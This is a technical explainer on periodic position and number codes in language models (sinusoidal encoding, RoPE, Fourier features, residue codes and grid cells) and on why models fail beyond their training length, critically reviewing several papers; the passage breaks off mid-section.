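# Periodic internal codes and the limits of extrapolation beyond the training range

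## What periodic codes are and why models are tested beyond their training range

A periodic code represents a quantity by the angles of several hands that turn at different fixed speeds, much as a clock represents the time of day. The time a hand takes to return to its starting angle is its period, and its current angle is its phase. Many language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, use periodic codes to represent both the position of each piece of text in the sequence and the value of numbers in the text. Engineers build the code for position into the network, but the code for numbers forms during training without anyone designing it.

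Each component of a periodic code repeats at a fixed interval, whereas texts and numbers can grow without limit. Models tend to do worse, sometimes abruptly, on texts longer or numbers larger than those they trained on. These failures have several possible causes, and only some of them involve periodicity.

### Tokens and attention

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits from a fixed vocabulary. The network replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

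Attention is the operation that lets one token draw information from others. From each token's vector the network computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with matrices that it learned in training. The query of the token at position $m$ then meets the key of the token at position $n$ in a dot product, which gives a score:

$$s_{m,n} = \frac{q_m \cdot k_n}{\sqrt{d}}$$

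Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. A function known as softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$a_{m,n} = \frac{e^{s_{m,n}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{m,j}}}$$

The token at position $m$ receives the average of all the values, weighted by $a_{m,n}$. A layer runs many copies of this procedure in parallel. Each copy, called a head, has its own matrices, and $d$ is the head dimension. In a language model that generates text from left to right, a mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

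In both formulas, $m$ and $n$ are only labels. Li (2026) points out in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that, without the mask, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way, so each word would get the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". The mask breaks this symmetry because a later token can attend to more tokens than an earlier one, but it doesn't provide a fine measure of distance, so designers add one.

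### The sinusoidal encoding

Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on position. Its coordinates come in pairs, a sine and a cosine of the same angle:

$$PE(pos, 2i) = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d_{\text{model}}}}\right), \qquad PE(pos, 2i+1) = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d_{\text{model}}}}\right)$$

Their standard model used token vectors of length $d_{\text{model}} = 512$, which gives 256 pairs of coordinates. Each pair gives the position of the tip of one clock hand. A toy vector of eight coordinates has four hands, which advance by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The fastest hand separates neighbouring tokens but completes a turn about every six tokens. The slowest barely moves from one token to the next, and takes thousands of tokens to complete a turn, so its angle can be used to tell distant positions apart. In the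 standard model, the periods grow geometrically from $2\pi$ (about 6.3) tokens towards $10000 \cdot 2\pi$ (about 62,800).

A plain count would also mark position, but Vaswani and colleagues chose waves because they expected them to make relations such as "three tokens back" easy for a network to learn. Moving $k$ tokens along the text rotates each sine-cosine pair in the code by an angle that depends only on $k$. For any given $k$, the code at position $pos + k$ is therefore a fixed linear function of the code at $pos$.

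They also tried a table with one learned vector per position and found nearly identical results. They chose sine waves because these might let a model handle sequences longer than any in its training. A sine has a value at every position, whereas a table that stops at position 512 has no entry for position 513. Anyone can compute the code for position 10,000, but the formulas don't guarantee that a network can use it there. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) tested this in *Train Short, Test Long* and found that the sinusoidal models did not extrapolate.

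### Rotary position embedding

Most open models now use rotary position embedding (RoPE), a descendant of the sinusoidal code. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed RoPE, which rotates the queries and keys just before the dot product and adds nothing to the token vectors.

Take a query with $d$ coordinates and group them into $d/2$ pairs. Each pair is an arrow in a plane. For a token at position $m$, RoPE turns arrow number $i$ through the angle $m\theta_i$:

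$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta_i & -\sin m\theta_i \\ \sin m\theta_i & \cos m\theta_i \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_i = \text{base}^{-2i/d}, \quad i = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

The base is a constant, originally 10,000. Keys get the same treatment at their own positions.

The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and on the angle between them. Suppose that before rotation the query's arrow in pair $i$ has length $|q_i|$ and angle $\alpha_i$, and the key's arrow has length $|k_i|$ and angle $\beta_i$. Rotation leaves the lengths alone and changes the angles to $\alpha_i + m\theta_i$ and $\beta_i + n\theta_i$. Adding up the pairs gives the score, apart from the constant $\sqrt{d}$:

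$$q_m \cdot k_n = \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} |q_i|\,|k_i| \cos\big(\alpha_i - \beta_i + (m-n)\theta_i\big)$$

The attention score depends on position only through the difference $m-n$. If the queries and keys are the same before rotation, the score of token 5,010 for token 5,007 equals that of token 10 for token 7. Su and colleagues started with this property as a requirement and derived the rotation as a solution. A text longer than those used in training is therefore new to RoPE because it contains longer distances between tokens, not because it contains later positions.

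Pair $i$ completes a turn after $T_i = 2\pi \cdot \text{base}^{2i/d}$ tokens. A head dimension of $d = 128$ gives 64 pairs, and with a base of 10,000 each pair's period is about 15 per cent longer than the previous pair's. The last column below assumes a training length of 4,096 tokens, as in Meta's Llama 2, which has this head dimension.

| Pair $i$ | Angle per token (radians) | Period (tokens) | Turns in 4,096 tokens |
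|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 652 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 | 65 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 6.5 |
| 48 | 0.001 | 6,283 | 0.65 |
| 63 | 0.000115 | 54,400 | 0.075 |

Pairs with short periods are called fast, and pairs with long periods are called slow. During training, the fastest pair goes around its circle hundreds of times. The slowest covers only 27 degrees of its circle, and 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn. If the text doubles to 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair reaches 54 degrees, well beyond the 27 degrees covered in training.

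Attention does not necessarily fade with distance, so odd angles at great distances may still do harm. Su and colleagues derived an upper bound on the attention score and showed that the bound tends to fall with distance. However, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key for which attention peaks at exactly that distance. With random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance. Scores do fade when all queries and keys are one constant vector, but this is uncommon in practice.

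RoPE has become widespread since 2022, but not universal. Li lists the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma families as using it. Some newer designs, such as GLM-5, rotate only part of each query and key, and Kimi K3 has no explicit position code. Several developers have raised RoPE's base, to 500,000 in Llama 3 for example, which lengthens the long periods far more than the short ones.

### Periodic codes for numbers

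A number can have the same kind of code. A Fourier feature of a number $a$ is a component of its representation that varies as a sine or cosine of $a$. The two usually come as a pair,

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the period, now in integers and not in tokens. With $T = 10$, each step of one turns the hand by 36 degrees. The number 7 sits at 252 degrees, and so do 17, 127 and 1,007. The feature gives the units digit and no hint of size. A feature with period 2 separates even from odd, and one with period 100 gives the last two digits. Trained language models do contain such features: Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of many of them.

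Because these periods are whole numbers, features with periods 2, 5 and 10 all repeat together every ten steps, so 7 and 17 receive identical codes. RoPE's periods, by contrast, are multiples of $2\pi$, and the longest is tens of thousands of tokens.

Before a model can represent a number it has to read it, and it may not read it in one piece. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, breaks large numbers up. Early tokenizers treated digits like any other characters and merged whatever strings were frequent, with haphazard results. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give the example of a vocabulary in which 710 may have a token of its own and 711 none. Later tokenizers follow fixed rules:

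| Rule | 1234567 becomes | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral | Singh and Strouse |
| Threes from the left | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Singh and Strouse |

Newer models still differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B also groups digits in threes from the left. In September 2026, token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) pointed to the same rule in two of Anthropic's Claude models, while Qwen2.5 used single digits. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes splitting from the right, so that 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567 and each token lines up with the millions, thousands or units. When the split starts from the left, a digit's place value depends on the length of the whole number.

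How a model represents a larger number depends on whether the number fits in a single token. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) notes that Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, while GPT-J, an older model, has them only up to 361. Within its single-token range, a model represents a larger number as a point further along the same waves. Beyond that range, the number is split into several tokens, each with its own code, and the model has to combine them. A failure on seven-digit sums may therefore come from how the model combines the codes, not from the waves.

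### Testing beyond the training range

A model's training range is the set of text lengths or number sizes that occurred in its training. Extrapolation means using the model outside that range. People attempt this because training over the whole desired range is expensive or impossible. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text length, because every query is compared with every key, so a text twice as long needs four times as many scores. Developers therefore cap the training length but, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes, want to run the trained model on much longer input. No collection of text contains every number, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) observes that many numbers occur too rarely in training for a model to learn their values from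 context.

The commonest measure of success on long texts is perplexity. The tester runs the model over a text of $N$ tokens, records the probability $p_t$ that it gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t\right)$$

A model that always assigned equal probability to 20 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and needs no special test material, but it mostly reflects the use of nearby text, as Xiao and Zhu warn. The last few hundred tokens are often enough to predict the next one, so a model could lose all access to the start of a long document with almost no change in its perplexity.

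Retrieval tests address that blind spot. The tester hides a fact at a known point in a long text, such as a random passkey or, in the needle-in-a-haystack variant, an odd sentence, and then asks the model for it. Repeating this over many text lengths and hiding places produces a grid that shows where retrieval fails. A pass shows that the model found one conspicuous item, but not that it could connect several facts or follow an argument through the document. Good perplexity with failed retrieval is a recognisable pattern, so a claim that a model "extrapolates" means little unless the reader knows which of the two measures it rests on. Arithmetic tests usually use a simpler measure, the share of exactly correct answers at each number of digits.

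### Repetition, unseen phases and other causes

When a model works up to the edge of its training range and fails beyond it, there are three competing explanations, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish.

Repetition, which engineers call aliasing, gives two different values the same code because every wave has completed a whole number of cycles between them. The network then cannot tell them apart, however well it trained. *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about the sinusoidal encoding, stating that the code is unique for positions below 10,000 and that the risk of ambiguity grows as positions increase. The formula behind that figure omits a factor of $2\pi$. More importantly, a sine and cosine pair never repeats a phase within one period, so no two positions can share a code until the slowest wave has completed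 a full period. In the RoPE case worked out above, that takes about 54,400 tokens. If such a model trains on 4,096 tokens and breaks down at 8,000, exact repetition is not the reason. It would be a plausible reason for failures from 10 onwards in a number code whose only periods are 2, 5 and 10.

An unseen phase is an angle, or a combination of angles, that never occurred in training even though the code has not repeated. The information is intact, but the network has had no chance to learn how to use it. The slowest RoPE pair at 54 degrees is an example. Pointing to unseen phases in general explains little, because as long as a code does not repeat, every untrained distance produces a new combination of angles, whether the model fails there or succeeds. The explanation is more useful when it specifies which pairs matter. The usual candidates are the slow pairs, because their individual angles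 are new, not just the combination. Li also describes work suggesting that slow pairs are poorly trained even at some angles that did occur, because ordinary text rarely contains sentences that depend on words thousands of tokens back.

The remaining causes would operate under any code, periodic or not. One is attention dilution, which occurs because softmax weights add up to one, so every extra token takes a share. If one relevant token scores 5 points above all the others, it receives about 13 per cent of the attention among 1,000 tokens and 1.5 per cent among 10,000.

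Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, first as plain digits, which the tokenizer groups in threes from the left, and then with commas, which force it to group them from the right. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent for GPT-4. Other separators such as "#" worked about as well for GPT-3.5, so the commas themselves were not the cause. GPT-3.5 erred mostly on sums whose answer had more digits than either number added. In those sums, the answer's tokens did not line up with the question's, and accuracy with plain digits was 8.25 per cent. Someone who knew that such models store numbers as waves, and saw only that last figure, could easily have mistaken this tokenization problem for a failure of the periodic code.

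The explanations make different predictions. If the code repeats, the model should confuse values that are a whole period apart, and no amount of further training on the same code should fix this. If unseen phases cause the errors, they should begin near the edge of the training range, and rescaling the code so that its angles fall back inside that range should reduce them. Errors from dilution or misaligned digits should persist after the periods are changed, and dilution should appear even in a model with no position code.

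## How far a periodic code can tell values apart

A code made of several waves can represent values unambiguously over a range far longer than its longest period. That range depends on the combination of periods and on how accurately a decoder can measure each phase. If the periods are whole numbers and the phases are exact, the range is the least common multiple of the periods.

### Whole-number periods

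A code with periods 7, 9 and 11 can represent each number by its remainders after division by those periods, so 500 becomes (3, 5, 5). The remainders for 9 and 11 are both 5, so the number must be 5 more than a multiple of 99. The first seven candidates are 5, 104, 203, 302, 401, 500 and 599. Divided by 7, they leave remainders of 5, 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so 500 is the only one of the seven that matches. The next candidate, 698, leaves 5 again, so it has the same code as the number 5.

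The general rule follows from the Chinese remainder theorem. If two numbers leave the same remainder for some period, their difference is a multiple of that period. If they agree for every period, their difference is a multiple of the least common multiple (LCM), the smallest positive number that all the periods divide. Hence

$$\text{integers labelled before the code repeats} = \text{LCM}(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_N)$$

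The periods 7, 9 and 11 have no common factors, so their LCM is their product, 693.

When periods share factors, the code's range is smaller than their product. The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 have a product of 10,000, but their least common multiple is 100, so the range is 100. The remainder for 100 already determines the other three, so the shorter periods don't help tell values apart. For example, 7, 107 and 100,007 all get the code (1, 2, 7, 7). Adding a period of 50 would leave the range at 100, while adding a period of 7 would raise it to 700.

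Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted these four periods to the number representations of language models, together with a linear coordinate, which grows in proportion to the number. Only the linear coordinate can separate 7 from 107. The periodic parts already give the last two digits, so an error of less than 50 in the linear coordinate still leaves the correct number as the closest candidate.

Remainders make addition easy because each one can be added separately, with nothing carried between them. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) illustrate this in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* with periods 7, 6 and 5, where 97 is (6, 1, 2) and 4 is (4, 4, 4). Adding each pair of remainders, and starting again from zero whenever a sum reaches its period, gives (3, 5, 1), the code for 101. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) uses the same property to add and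 multiply numbers stored as long vectors. However, the total also wraps around when it reaches the LCM of the periods. With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the LCM is 100, so adding 60 and 70 gives the code for 30. If the code's repetition causes an arithmetic error, the wrong answer should therefore differ from the right one by a multiple of the LCM.

### Noise and the brain's grid cells

Real phases are never exact, so two values can be confused long before their codes become identical. The best-studied example is grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which is the main source of input to the hippocampus. A rat's grid cell fires whenever the animal is near any corner of an imaginary triangular lattice covering the floor. Neighbouring cells share a lattice spacing, so together they indicate where the rat is within one tile of the lattice, but not which tile.

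When Fiete and colleagues wrote, experimenters had measured lattice spacings of about 30 to 70 cm, and extrapolation suggested a maximum of 1 to 10 m. Wild rats forage over 100 m to 1 km. A 2006 preprint, *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system*, proposed that the brain represents positions over such distances by combining lattices of different spacing, just as remainders combine to identify a number. Fiete and colleagues then asked what range such a code could cover if the brain reads its phases imperfectly.

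In an example simplified to positions along a line, the periods are 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm, and the three phases first repeat exactly at 2,356.2 cm. But after only 108 cm, the phases are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 cm past their starting values. A decoder that measures phases to within 1 cm can't tell this position from the start, so the usable range is less than 5 per cent of the full 2,356.2 cm.

More hands compensate for poor readings. If a reader can measure each phase to within a fraction $\delta$ of a turn, each hand has roughly $1/\delta$ distinguishable states, and the number of combinations multiplies with every hand. Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018), in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, derived the resulting range for $M$ well-chosen periods, measured in units of the shortest one:

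$$L_{\max} = \left(\frac{c}{\delta}\right)^{M-1}$$

The constant $c$ depends on the periods and approaches 0.5 as $M$ grows, even if the periods are random. With twelve hands, halving the reading error multiplies the range by $2^{11}$, or 2,048. Fiete and colleagues calculated that twelve lattices with periods from 30 to 74 cm, each readable to a fifth of a turn, could cover 2,000 m at a resolution of 6 cm.

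A code's range is still limited when its periods have no common multiple. Vágó and Ujfalussy show that such a code never repeats exactly but comes back ever closer to its starting point as the distance grows. With two periods, the range is very sensitive to their ratio, and the golden ratio (about 1.618) works best. With ten periods, almost any choice of ratio works well.

When a reading error causes one position to be confused with another, the estimate can be far off. With periods 17, 18 and 19, position 16 has the code (16, 16, 16) and position 5,813 has (16, 17, 18). Misreading one hand by one step and another by two therefore moves the estimate by 5,797 steps. These large jumps also help to catch errors if the system uses only a small part of the range. Suppose the periods are 15, 17, 19 and 22, and no position exceeds 250. A mistake in any one remainder then moves the decoded position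 by at least 4,845 steps, outside the permitted range, where it can be detected. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) describes this geometrically. As position increases, the phases trace a line that winds around a torus, a doughnut-like space with one circular direction for each hand. If the range is kept short, wide gaps remain between the windings, so a slightly wrong set of phases still lies closest to the correct point.

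The 2,000 m figure is a calculated capacity, and nobody has shown that rats use it. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* favours a nested code, in which the longest period locates the animal roughly and the shorter ones refine the estimate, like successive digits of a number. Such a code can tell positions apart only within its longest period. In *Grid-cell modules remain coordinated when neural activity is dissociated*, Waaga, Agmon and colleagues (2022) recorded from rats in darkness and found that lattices of different spacing stayed in step, as a combined code requires. However, real lattices are less uniform than those in the theory. In *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules*, Redman, Acosta-Mendoza and colleagues (2025) found spacings from about 65 to 90 cm in a group of cells that supposedly shared one period.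 According to a review, *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, the purpose of the different scales is undetermined.

### RoPE's periods never line up

RoPE resembles the nested code. Its periods form a geometric series, and its slowest hand turns only 27 degrees within Llama 2's training length.

Barbero and colleagues prove that no RoPE pair returns exactly to its starting angle after a whole number of tokens. If a pair did return after $n$ tokens, then $n\theta_i = 2\pi k$ for some whole number $k$, and $\pi$ would be a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, but no such equation exists. They also show that every pair comes arbitrarily close to its starting angle. The fastest pair, which turns one radian per token, returns to within about one degree after 44 tokens.

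A single pair's near-return is harmless if other pairs still distinguish the two distances. The slowest pair completes its first turn after about 54,400 tokens, but the next three pairs are then 56, 120 and 194 degrees past their starting angles. Vágó and Ujfalussy's argument for random periods suggests how rarely all the pairs would nearly return together. Suppose a reader confuses two codes only if every phase agrees to within a fifth of a turn. A random phase agrees this closely with probability 0.4, and 64 independent phases all do so with probability $0.4^{64}$, about 3 in $10^{26}$. RoPE's phases aren't random, and the slow ones all barely change over short distances, but accidental repetition is still unlikely to be a problem for an attention head that uses all its pairs.

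A head that relies on a single pair is far more exposed to repetition. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B, a Google model, puts most of the length of its queries and keys into the slow pairs, often in narrow bands. They also prove that, if the text is long enough, a head with only one pair cannot keep its attention on a chosen token at every position where that token might sit. They note that with a base of 10,000, the slowest pair would turn about twice in the 128,000-token context of Llama 3, which actually uses a larger base. Repetition in a slow pair is therefore a reasonable concern for texts of that length.

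### The proposed aliasing limit

Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, turns this concern into a general limit. He treats the slowest pair as the model's global reference for position and requires the text to end before that pair completes a turn:

$$L < 2\pi \cdot \text{base}$$

A base of 10,000 allows about 62,800 tokens, which is more than the 54,400 above because the formula rounds the slowest speed to 1/base. According to Liu, a model "fundamentally cannot distinguish" position 0 from a position about 62,000 tokens later.

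Liu proves that one pair repeats and concludes that the whole code repeats. Applied to the fastest pair, the same reasoning would limit every RoPE model to about six tokens. Liu explains that slower pairs resolve the ambiguity of faster ones, as in the Chinese remainder theorem, but he doesn't allow for faster pairs doing the same for the slowest. He supports his limit with a plot in which the similarity between two positions falls smoothly from 1 to −1 and climbs back to nearly 1 at 62,832 tokens. That curve fits only the slowest pair. For a vector with equal length in all 64 pairs, the cosines at that distance average close to zero.

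Even if the limit were sound, it couldn't explain the failures that prompted interest in the subject. By Liu's calculation, a context of 4,096 tokens needs a base of only 652, and Llama 2's base is 15 times that. Yet he reports community tests in which the model's perplexity rises abruptly just past 4,096 tokens. Liu presents his limit as necessary, not sufficient, so an earlier failure doesn't contradict it. But something other than repetition must cause that failure. A limit that depends only on the base would also be the same for Llama 2 7B and the first LLaMA 7B, which have the same base and number of layers. The first LLaMA 7B, however, has a context of 2,048 tokens, and Liu describes early LLaMA models as degrading around their training length.

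To account for early failures, Liu adds a stricter condition, which says that the slowest pair must barely turn at all. He assumes that each layer multiplies the loss of alignment, and obtains

$$\text{base} \ge \frac{L}{\arccos(\varepsilon^{1/N})}$$

for $N$ layers and a required similarity $\varepsilon$. With his setting of 0.95 and Llama 2's 32 layers, a base of 10,000 supports only about 570 tokens, far fewer than the 4,096 that the model handles. The multiplication is doubtful in any case, since each layer rotates newly computed queries and keys and does not pass the rotation on. Liu's two conditions thus put the limit at 570 and 62,800 tokens, and neither is near the length at which the model fails.

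*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B deteriorated at about 43 per cent of its maximum context of 131,072 tokens, and took this as support for the claim that the code repeats after 62,832 tokens. But that figure is calculated from a slowest speed described as typical for models of that size. Qwen's published configuration for this model sets the base at 1,000,000, which raises Liu's limit to about 6.3 million tokens.

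Context length can be limited for reasons other than repetition. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026), for example, derives a limit from the conflict between telling neighbouring positions apart and keeping a stable preference for the right content.

### Familiar codes and new angles

Whole-number periods and RoPE's periods lead to opposite situations outside the training range. Training on every integer from 0 to 999 covers all 100 phase combinations of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The periodic part of 1,007 is identical to that of 7, so it contains no unseen phase. This repetition can explain confusion between the two numbers if the linear coordinate fails to separate them. But 7 and 107 also have identical periodic parts, and the model has learned to handle that, so repetition alone doesn't explain a failure that starts at 1,000. The linear coordinate does reach new values there.

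When a model trained with RoPE on 4,096-token contexts runs at 5,000 tokens, the code has not repeated, but the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions reach phases that did not occur in training.

Codes can stay distinct over a much longer range than they stay usable. In *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs*, Yim, Sadun and colleagues (2021) modelled a neuron that fires when its weighted grid-cell inputs add up to more than a threshold. The inputs stay unique up to the LCM of the periods, but the neuron can produce every possible firing pattern only over a distance that grows with the sum of the periods. For periods 7, 9 and 11, the LCM is 693 and the sum is 27.

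Their smallest example, with periods 2 and 3, shows why. Position 1 is odd and leaves remainder 1, and position 2 is even and leaves remainder 2. Positions 4 and 5 recombine the same four features, so the totals must satisfy

$$s(1) + s(2) = s(4) + s(5)$$

The neuron cannot fire at 1 and 2 while staying silent at both 4 and 5. Training on positions 1, 2 and 4 also fixes the total at position 5, whether or not that total is useful there. What the neuron learned at other positions therefore determines its output for an untrained combination of familiar phases.

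For a given query and key, each of RoPE's slow pairs of dimensions adds a cosine of the distance between tokens to the attention score. The part of that curve within the training length determines the rest. For Llama 2's slowest pair, training shaped the first 27 degrees of the curve but never tested the values beyond that point.

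## Two theories of attention at untrained distances

For a fixed query and key, the RoPE attention score is a sum of waves that depend on the distance between the two tokens, with one wave per pair of dimensions. Two groups disagree about whether this periodicity helps with long texts. Hua, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Position Embedding*, argue that the repetition lets attention extend to new distances, but that other parts of the network interfere with this. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, prove that the sum becomes unreliable as texts get longer, regardless of the lengths the model was trained on.

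### How repetition could help

Take a pair with a period of 100 tokens in a model that trained on 512-token texts. At distance 600 its angle is the same as at 500, 400 or 100, so training has already shaped what the pair contributes there. Hua and colleagues call this periodic extension. They derive it by comparing attention with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of waves and gives each wave a coefficient. With complex numbers as a shorthand for angles, the score at distance $n$ is such a sum:

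$$h(n) = \sum_m h_m(n), \qquad h_m(n) = H_m e^{i\omega_m n}, \qquad h_m\!\left(n + \frac{2\pi}{\omega_m}\right) = h_m(n)$$

Here $\omega_m$ is the angle that pair $m$ turns per token, and the coefficient $H_m$ comes from the query and the key. Each pair's contribution repeats after one period.

RoPE models still fail on texts longer than those they were trained on. Hua and colleagues attribute this failure to "spectrum damage", in which waves of other frequencies contaminate the wave belonging to a pair of dimensions. They trace the damage to linear layers, activation functions and the limited training length.

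In a linear layer, every output coordinate is a weighted sum of all the input coordinates. Suppose that a share $\sigma$ of what pair $m$ carries really varies at another speed $\omega_o$. Its contribution becomes

$$H_m\left[(1-\sigma)e^{i\omega_m n} + \sigma e^{i\omega_o n}\right],$$

which no longer repeats with the pair's period. If the two periods are 10 and 7 tokens, the first wave is back at its start after 10 tokens, but the second is three sevenths of a turn past its own.

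Activation functions, the nonlinear steps between linear layers, create speeds that weren't there before. Squaring, for example, turns two waves with speeds of 0.5 and 0.3 radians per token into a constant and four new waves:

$$(\cos 0.5n + \cos 0.3n)^2 = 1 + \cos 0.8n + \cos 0.2n + \tfrac12\cos n + \tfrac12\cos 0.6n$$

The new speeds are the sum of the old ones, their difference and the double of each.

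The training length causes problems by cutting the slow waves short. Cutting any wave to $N$ tokens spreads its spectrum over neighbouring frequencies, and if the wave doesn't complete a turn within $N$ tokens, the spread is wider than the wave's own frequency. Hua and colleagues give a formula in which the spectrum keeps a sharp spike at the wave's true frequency. The spike is proportional to the number of whole turns, so it vanishes for slow waves. The textbook spectrum of a truncated wave has no such spike, and their derivation doesn't produce one. But the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the spike, because this part of the theory restates the unseen-phase explanation in signal-processing terms.

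The argument about linear layers and activations is weaker. RoPE rotates queries and keys after the linear layer that computes them. For any given query and key, the contribution of each pair of dimensions therefore repeats exactly with distance, however earlier layers mixed their inputs. Mixing can matter only if the queries and keys themselves vary with position in a wavelike way. Hua and colleagues illustrate this effect with a simulated one-layer network and two waves, but don't measure it in a trained language model.

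### Fourier Position Embedding and its tests

Their remedy, Fourier Position Embedding (FoPE), modifies RoPE in three steps:

1. Set to zero every speed below $2\pi/N$, where $N$ is the training length. These pairs stop rotating and compare content in the same way at every distance.
2. Choose a set of speeds to mix in. It includes RoPE's own speeds and can include others between 0 and $\pi$.
3. In each pair that still rotates, replace the single wave with $e^{i\omega_m n} + \sum_\omega a_\omega e^{i\omega n}$. The weights $a_\omega$ are random numbers that differ between heads and stay fixed during training. Their spread is a setting, which Hua and colleagues put at 0.3 for their smallest model and 0.6 for their largest.

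The third step doesn't quite fit the theory. The new mixture doesn't repeat with the pair's period either, and its weights are drawn before training, so they can match the network's later mixing only by chance. In the published code, the mixture also multiplies queries and keys separately, which produces terms that depend on both positions and not just on the distance between them. If the step works, the reason may be something other than better periodic extension.

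Hua and colleagues trained models of 60 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 512-token texts and ran 1,000 passkey trials at each test length. RoPE's accuracy fell to zero at 1,024 tokens, while FoPE's stayed stable at every length tested. On long texts, FoPE had lower perplexity than RoPE but slightly higher perplexity than ALiBi. ALiBi uses no waves and lowers attention in proportion to distance. Its passkey accuracy declined steadily with length, so its low perplexity came from nearby text.

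A larger test fine-tuned SmolLM-1.7B, an open model with a 2,048-token context, at 4,096 tokens with each encoding. On texts longer than 8,000 tokens, FoPE raised the score on TREC, a question-classification task, from 36 to 51, and on the TriviaQA quiz from 25.0 to 33.9. On TriviaQA texts shorter than 4,000 tokens, it lowered the score from 36.5 to 33.3. On SAMSum, a dialogue-summarisation task, FoPE nearly doubled the score even below 4,000 tokens, from 10.3 to 19.8, which better extrapolation can't explain because those texts are within the training range.

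When Hua and colleagues applied the parts of FoPE separately to a 60-million-parameter model, mixing the waves helped more on long texts, while stopping the slow pairs improved the fit to the training data more.

Their most informative experiment used toy models of 20 million parameters, again with a training length of 512. One variant moved each RoPE speed to the nearest value at which its pair completes whole cycles. Another had no position code. Some models also normalised each query and key to mean 0 and variance 1 before the rotation. The table gives the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

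| Position code | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 5.50 | 6.01 | 6.58 | 7.16 |
| RoPE, normalised | 5.46 | 5.56 | 5.89 | 6.66 |
| Whole-cycle RoPE | 5.72 | 5.86 | 6.18 | 6.67 |
| Whole-cycle RoPE, normalised | 5.69 | 5.89 | 6.27 | 6.81 |
| None | 5.65 | 6.03 | 6.60 | 6.99 |

At twice the training length, ordinary RoPE's loss rises by 0.51, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.7. The whole-cycle version's loss rises by only 0.14, although it starts higher than ordinary RoPE's at the training length. This supports the claim that partial turns harm extrapolation.

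Normalisation helps ordinary RoPE even more, although it changes none of the angles. Hua and colleagues explain this with a measurement on Llama 2 7B. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the query and key coordinates that don't complete a cycle in training have the largest absolute values in every layer. A large constant part in one of these slow pairs adds the same function of distance to every attention score, and beyond the training length that function takes values that did not occur in training. Normalisation shrinks the constant part. The damage from an unseen phase thus depends on how much the pair contributes to the score.

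The whole-cycle model also gets worse on longer texts, even though none of the phases are new. Its code repeats every 512 tokens, so distance 600 has the same code as distance 88. Its loss is 0.95 higher at 8,192 tokens than at 512, and the loss of the model without a position code rises by 1.34. These models are tiny and have poor perplexity even on short texts, but much of their decline is unrelated to unseen phases.

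### When a sum of rotations behaves like noise

According to *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Du and colleagues hold the query and key vectors fixed and treat the distance between them as random. They don't ask which angles occurred in training.

The proof starts with a single wave, whose peaks and troughs cancel over a long stretch of text. If the wave has height 1 and speed $\omega$, its average over $M$ distances is at most $\pi/(M\omega)$ in size. At 0.01 radians per token and 10,000 tokens, this bound is about 0.03.

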